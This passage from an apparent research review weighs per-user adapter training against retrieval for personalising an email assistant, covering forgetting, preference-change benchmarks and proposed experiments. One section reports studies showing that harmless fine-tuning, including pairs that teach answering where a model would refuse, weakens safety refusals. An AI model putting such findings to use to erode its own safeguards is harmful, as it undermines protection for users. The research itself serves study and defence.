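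In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer task sequences by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent and varied tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
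| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, still lowered the average score on 11 outside tests from 59.5% to 53.1%. The KL penalty helped this model somewhat, but gave no consistent benefit across model sizes.

Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty applies to the wrong prompts. It keeps the policy close to the reference on the current task, whereas forgetting happens on earlier ones. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

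B × √(H × D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies on the old task's prompts. For Ana, a penalty calculated on library emails would do little to protect her newsletter unless the two were similar.

CPO protects old tasks without storing their data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the weights that move most do seem to be the important ones. But like EWC, CPO would also protect the habits that Ana wants to change.

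### Whether the benefit carries over to online DPO

The closest evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested offline SimPO with correct answers from a dataset and incorrect ones from another model. This caused about as much forgetting as imitation did. An on-policy method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little as GRPO. Learning from rejected answers evidently did not reduce forgetting by itself.

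Online DPO should therefore forget less than offline DPO, but none of these experiments compared the two directly. The proof does not cover DPO either, because it applies to a reward of 0 or 1, where training can stop once every answer is correct. DPO has no such stopping point, and likelihood displacement could do further damage. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat training also lowered accuracy in maths, even with fresh responses.

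On-policy training also protects least against forgetting when a user's preferences change most. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on-policy began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything it already did. This could happen to Ana's model in July, when she may have to supply the formal emails herself.

### Safety after harmless training

Training on Ana's feedback could change how the assistant responds to dangerous requests, even though none of the feedback concerns them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became easier to push into unsafe answers after training on school maths, film-review sentiment or code, and treats this as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

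Small adapters do not reliably stop new training from erasing what a model learned before. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters for the same model on several harmless datasets, including GSM8K, and found it about as safe at the end as at the start. Across four models, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average at the end. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

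Differences in training explain some of the disagreement. *DataRx* (2026) links the damage to the learning rate and to how safe the model was at the start. Models trained at higher rates usually learned the task better but lost more safety. This trade-off is a problem for Ana, whose adapter needs a fairly high rate to learn anything from a few dozen choices. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety kept declining as training went on, though only mildly for maths and code, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it recover. There is little direct evidence on adapter size. In image generators, *SPQR* (2025) found that LoRA preserved safety better than training more of the network, and that higher-rank adapters lost more of it.

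Some of the disagreement also comes from measurement. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that results varied among five models trained in almost the same way. It also warns against counting only refusals, since a model that refuses most unsafe requests can still give worse answers to the rest.

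The content of harmless data also affects whether training makes a model more harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA training on ordinary instructions barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's harm score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. The experimenters then reworded the requests to make the model more likely to refuse them but kept the harmless answers, so the examples taught it to answer where it would have refused. The harm score after training was 1.07 when the original model refused 6% of the requests, and 2.03 when it refused 88%.

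If the assistant refuses to describe a thriller about a poisoner and Ana innocently writes the description herself, her text and the refusal make a reasonable preference pair. But training on a few pairs like this could weaken refusals in general, so a developer should check them first.

Large-scale DPO can also affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested successive versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model. The share of unsafe answers rose during the DPO stage in both main branches. In the branch without extended reasoning, the share on one benchmark was 3.0% before DPO and 3.9% after the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. The base model's share was 39.0%. The stages used different data, so the rise can't be attributed to the DPO loss itself.

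### Hundreds of updates

For Ana, whether her preferences are compatible seems to matter most. Formality and a dislike of exclamation marks hardly conflict, so learning one need not damage the other, as Kleine Buening and colleagues found with compatible preferences. A preference that appears in many clear examples should survive better than one she expressed once in February, although the evidence for this is weaker. The effect of the order in which preferences are learned is hard to predict, and that order depends on what happens in the user's life anyway.

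These conclusions rest on sequences of only two stages (Bhandari and colleagues), three (Paula and colleagues) and five (Luo and colleagues). Each stage was much larger than one of Ana's updates would be, so the results may not carry over to many tiny updates. A small loss per update could easily go unnoticed in such short tests. If every update removed 1% of an earlier preference's remaining margin, 59% of the original margin would be left after a year of weekly updates, but less than 3% after a year of nightly ones.

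Longer experiments do not settle whether repeated updates erase earlier learning. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistant stayed stable for a year when its feedback was accurate, but it did the same kind of task throughout. Kim and Kim saw a decline in OPPU adapters retrained on accumulated texts, but this is hard to call forgetting because the old texts were still in the training data.

The missing test would follow real users through hundreds of updates and save a copy of the adapter after each one. Every month, users would judge a few of their old pairs again, and researchers would drop any choices the users no longer agreed with. The researchers would test every copy on the remaining pairs and on fixed sets of general and safety questions. They would also train a new adapter from scratch on all the choices each user still endorsed. If the new adapter matched an old preference that the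 continually updated one had lost, the sequence of updates would have caused the loss. If neither matched it, the user had probably given too little evidence to learn it from.

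## Whether changing the weights adds anything to retrieval

Training an adapter on Ana's emails carries the risks of forgetting and of learning from bad feedback. Those risks are worth taking only if the adapter writes better drafts than a strong model with her past emails in its prompt, or equally good drafts at lower cost.

### The first direct comparison

Salemi and Zamani (2025, first posted in 2024) compared the two approaches on the seven LaMP tasks in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They gave FlanT5-XXL (11 billion parameters) either four retrieved records from the user's history, a LoRA adapter trained only on that history, or both. On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07% and the combination by 15.98%. The combination beat retrieval alone on only four of the seven tasks. The retrieval figure comes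 from a system that picks a search method for each request. Retrieval with BM25 alone gained roughly half as much, still far more than the adapters.

Salemi and Zamani's main explanation is that one person supplies too little data. The average history had between 16 and 205 records, depending on the task. On five tasks, users with longer histories were more likely to benefit from an adapter. Overall, retrieval was less likely to help users with longer histories, perhaps because relevant records are harder to find in a long history. For paper titles, longer histories did not make adapters more likely to help, perhaps because co-authors had done much of the writing, as with SPRInG's abstracts.

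Adapters helped most with email subject lines, the only task based on private data. Salemi and Zamani suggest that the model had already seen much of the public data behind the other tasks. Ana's emails are private too, but the gain on the subject line task was small. The adapter raised ROUGE-1 from 0.335 to 0.343, while retrieval raised it to 0.433.

The set-up put adapters at a disadvantage on two tasks. In the citation task, the adapter was trained to write abstracts from titles but tested on predicting which paper the user would cite, and in the tweet task, it was trained to complete tweets but tested on rewriting them. Even where training matched the test, the adapters learned surprisingly little. Fifty passes over each user's film tags raised accuracy only from 35.9% to 36.0%, so the training settings may have been poor.

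### A different result after task training

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, found almost the opposite. They used a Llama-2-7B model already trained on each task with other people's data, and chose users with long histories, as OPPU did. The table shows the percentage improvement over the same model without personalisation, which for product ratings is the percentage reduction in average error.

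| Task | Retrieval, Salemi and Zamani | Adapter, Salemi and Zamani | Retrieval, Sui and colleagues | Adapter, Sui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 33.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Email subjects | 29.3 | 2.4 | – | – |
| News categories | – | – | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Film tags | 19.8 | 0.3 | 17.4 | 31.7 |
| Product ratings | 14.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 |
| News headlines | 15.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 16.1 |
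| Paper titles | 0.4 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 12.2 |
| Tweets | 2.7 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

In the later experiment, adapters beat retrieval on every task except news categories, although the difference on tweets was no larger than the variation between runs. Task training probably explains part of the reversal. Retrieved records provide both information about the user and examples of good answers, but the examples help only if the model hasn't already been trained on the task.

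The longer histories may explain another part, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Accurate* that the amount of data mattered less than how similar a user's records were to one another. They measured this similarity with a concentration score, roughly the average cosine similarity between the user's records and the record in the densest part of the history. Among users with similar scores, the ranking of adapters and retrieval hardly changed with history length. The table gives accuracy on film tags for three of their nine groups, each with ten users.

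| Concentration | Adapter | Retrieval | Both, on all records | Records split between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66–0.68 | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.74–0.76 | 55.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 66.9% |
| 0.82–0.84 | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

The last column is Yang and colleagues' method, PUR. It trains the adapter on the records closest to the centre of the history and keeps the others for retrieval, which it uses only for requests far from that centre. The figures overstate PUR's performance because they show the best of nine ways to divide the records, chosen by testing on the same users. However, a rule derived from these results also did best on four other tasks. Ana writes reviews, newsletters and customer emails, so her history is probably scattered, and an adapter trained on all of it could make her drafts worse than retrieval alone would.

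PUR is also faster than retrieval. Adding four retrieved records to the prompt more than doubled the response time. For one user with a concentrated history, the adapter alone took 0.79 seconds per request, retrieval 1.78 and PUR 0.93. An adapter could therefore be worth having even if it only matched retrieval in quality.

Sui and colleagues question the need to train a whole adapter for each user. They found that 32 directions learned from other users' adapters accounted for 54 to 68% of the squared size of a new user's adapter, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Their system, LINEUP, therefore learns a bank of 32 small shared adapters. It uses a user's history to select candidates from the bank and the current request to adjust the mixture. Training for that user changes only eight numbers.

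LINEUP tagged films with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for OPPU's private adapters and 55.2% for retrieval. A comparable version without the eight numbers still reached 63.4%, but accuracy fell to 49.7% when random candidates replaced those suggested by the user's history. Adapting the weights to the user therefore helped a great deal, while training them separately for that user added little. Sui and colleagues did not test LINEUP with retrieved text in the prompt.

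Other evidence that the two approaches complement each other is incomplete. COPE scored higher with retrieval than without it, but Kim and Kim never tested SPRInG's mixing without an adapter. All these experiments used fairly small models, and stronger ones may make better use of text. In *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark based on logs of user behaviour, retrieved excerpts beat compressed memories with all 19 models, but by less with stronger models. A comparison on Llama-2 may therefore underestimate what a current model could do with Ana's notes.

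### Facts, style and rating habits

Retrieval should do best with facts and recent events. A library's new delivery address may appear in only one email, which the system can retrieve as soon as Ana sends it. An adapter would have to learn the address exactly from that one email, and could still invent an address for a library she had never mentioned.

An adapter should do better than retrieval with a stable style, which consists of many small habits spread over hundreds of texts. It should also help with rating habits. If Ana's ratings typically vary by one star around their average, estimating that average from four retrieved reviews would give a typical error of half a star, while using 100 reviews would reduce it to a tenth of a star. But a program could calculate the average from all her reviews and add it to the prompt, so this advantage depends on the habit being hard to summarise.

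Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested both methods with factual questions about 50 simulated users. Some of the facts appeared in the user's history and others did not. Both methods had the same instruction to admit when something had not come up.

| Method | Correct when the fact was in the history | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 35.3% | 99.0% |
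| Adapter | 70.7% | 53.3% |

Retrieval rarely invented a fact, as predicted, but it also missed most of the facts that were there. A system that always denied knowing anything would score 0% on facts that were there and 100% on facts that weren't. With the two columns weighted equally, retrieval averages 67% and the adapter 62%, so they differ mainly in the kind of mistake they make. If a user asks for a delivery address, wrongly denying knowledge of it does less harm than inventing one.

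Deng's results on style vary by model. On Qwen3-4B, adapters made each token of unseen stories by 50 authors about 1.6 times as likely on average, while retrieval made it only 1.06 times as likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters had almost no effect. The measure also favours adapters, since training directly raises the probability of the user's texts. Tweets are probably the best test of style in the LaMP results, and Sui and colleagues found that adapters and retrieval performed about equally on them.

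The results for ratings conflict. In Sui and colleagues' experiment, an adapter reduced the average error from 0.221 to 0.181 stars, and retrieval reduced it only to 0.216. Salemi and Zamani found that retrieval did better, with an error of 0.264 compared with 0.301 for the best adapter. Deng's adapters predicted only 31.5% of ratings correctly, whereas always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%. This was partly because the adapters often wrote answers such as "4/5" instead of a single digit. Restricting the output to the digits 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%. A perfect score is implausible for this task, so the test may have revealed the answers.

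The results therefore only partly confirm the prediction by task type. Retrieval works better for detecting that a fact is missing, but adapters are not consistently better for style or ratings.

### Problems with the measurements

Suppose Ana actually wrote "Your twelve copies will arrive on Friday." If an assistant writes "Your ten copies will arrive on Friday," it matches six of her seven words and scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1, even though the number is wrong. "We will deliver all 12 books this Friday" has the right number but scores only 0.27. ROUGE also rewards matching what Ana would have written herself, although she may use an assistant because she wants something better. Many of the methods differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 in ROUGE, which is weak evidence that she would be more satisfied with one than another. Accuracy on tags and ratings is easier to interpret, but those tasks are less like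 writing an email.

Simulated users have a different weakness, because the model that plays the user may share tendencies with the model under test or with the judge. In Deng's style experiment, the winner depended on the judge. A Claude judge preferred the adapter's text in about 60% of comparisons, while Amazon's Nova preferred it in 46%.

Most comparisons of adapters and retrieval also don't include a known change in preference. On LaMP, a method that learned Ana's chatty style but failed to adapt when her preference changed in July could still score well. Three benchmarks address parts of this problem.

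### Benchmarks with feedback and changing preferences

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang et al., 2025) tests whether systems can learn from feedback on their own earlier work. The benchmark combines 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative writing tasks. A program or a language model criticises the system's answers to training tasks, and the system then attempts new ones. None of the three advanced memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, consistently beat plain retrieval from the same logs. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did best with no memory.

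These results suggest that a developer should try simple retrieval before building an elaborate memory. They are less relevant to Ana, because the benchmark mainly measures general task performance rather than one person's tastes. The simulated user can also consult the correct answer or marking criteria when giving feedback, which real users cannot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may bias their results. In the SLIFT experiments described earlier, feedback from real users was much less usable.

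*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer preferences that users reveal only indirectly, for example in an email they want polished. The benchmark has 1,000 simulated users and about 20,000 preferences. The frontier models tested chose the best of four responses only 37 to 48% of the time. Their accuracy was 40.1% for unchanged preferences and 35.4% for changed ones, although the second figure varied widely between tests. Removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty.

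Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to keep notes on each user. The model reads the history in sections and rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each one. It scored 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for a version trained to read the full history and 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Training clearly helped here, but it changed weights that all users share, while the information about each user stayed in text. But GPT-5 generated and checked the data, so the trained model may have partly learned how GPT-5 portrays people's behaviour.

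*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preference changes that users never announce. For example, Ana might mention that she has won a library contract without saying that she now wants formal emails. The benchmark contains six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, and a total of 4,245 questions with five possible responses each. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

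The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Outdated preferences accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, against the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Failure to update is therefore a consistent problem, but it explains only a small part of the errors.

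On changed preferences, using ten turns retrieved by BM25 instead of the full history lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.1% to 42.2%. A question about writing style shares few words with a conversation about a new contract, and BM25 found the conversation about the relevant life event less often than random selection would have.

Perfect retrieval would not have been enough either. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0% respectively, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. For Ana's assistant, asking whether she still wants chatty emails could be more useful than a better search.

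The questions are artificial, but Li and colleagues based how often preferences change on a 13-week study of 160 people. After 17.5% of the planned life events that took place, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. When shown the old preference and the life event, at least two of three annotators chose the benchmark's intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions.

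HorizonBench does not compare these methods with per-user adapters, so retrieval's failure is not evidence that adapters would succeed. An adapter trained on Ana's emails up to June might be even slower to change. Comparisons of adapters and retrieval rarely include real changes of preference, and these benchmarks of preference change do not test per-user adapters. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) replaces the simulated users of earlier versions with records from 200 anonymised real people and also penalises excessive personalisation. However, past behaviour still cannot show which of two new drafts a person would choose.

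### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have the same people use three versions of one assistant. One would store preferences and past interactions as text, one would train an adapter, and one would do both. All three would learn from the same log of edits and choices and have equal computing budgets. The text-only version could use the compute it didn't need for training to run longer prompts or a stronger model, since a developer would have that option in practice.

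Each version would need a copy that used another volunteer's data, as in WASP's test with other people's histories. These copies raise a privacy problem because an adapter trained on another volunteer's data could put details about that volunteer's customers into Ana's draft. The researchers would need to get consent and remove names and account details before training.

Once a week, each volunteer would choose between two drafts for a real request, without knowing which versions had written them. With 300 volunteers, six months would produce 7,800 choices. Five comparisons matter most: both methods together against text alone, the adapter against text alone, and each of the three versions against its copy with a stranger's data. Divided equally, that is 1,560 choices per comparison. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% with 80% probability takes about 780 independent choices, so the extra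 choices would allow somewhat for the similarity between choices made by the same person.

The volunteers would also report every month whether and when their preferences had changed. At the rate in the HorizonBench study, 300 people would experience roughly 300 clusters of changes in six months, though only some would affect how an assistant should write. The researchers could then compare the versions on the first few requests after each change, and separately on requests that depend on facts, style or ratings.

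Training a private adapter for each user would be worthwhile if people preferred responses that used both the adapter and retrieved text to responses that used retrieved text alone, and if that advantage disappeared when the adapter came from somebody else. If a stranger's adapter worked just as well, one shared adapter would be enough. If people liked the responses that used only retrieved text just as much, a developer would not need to change the weights.
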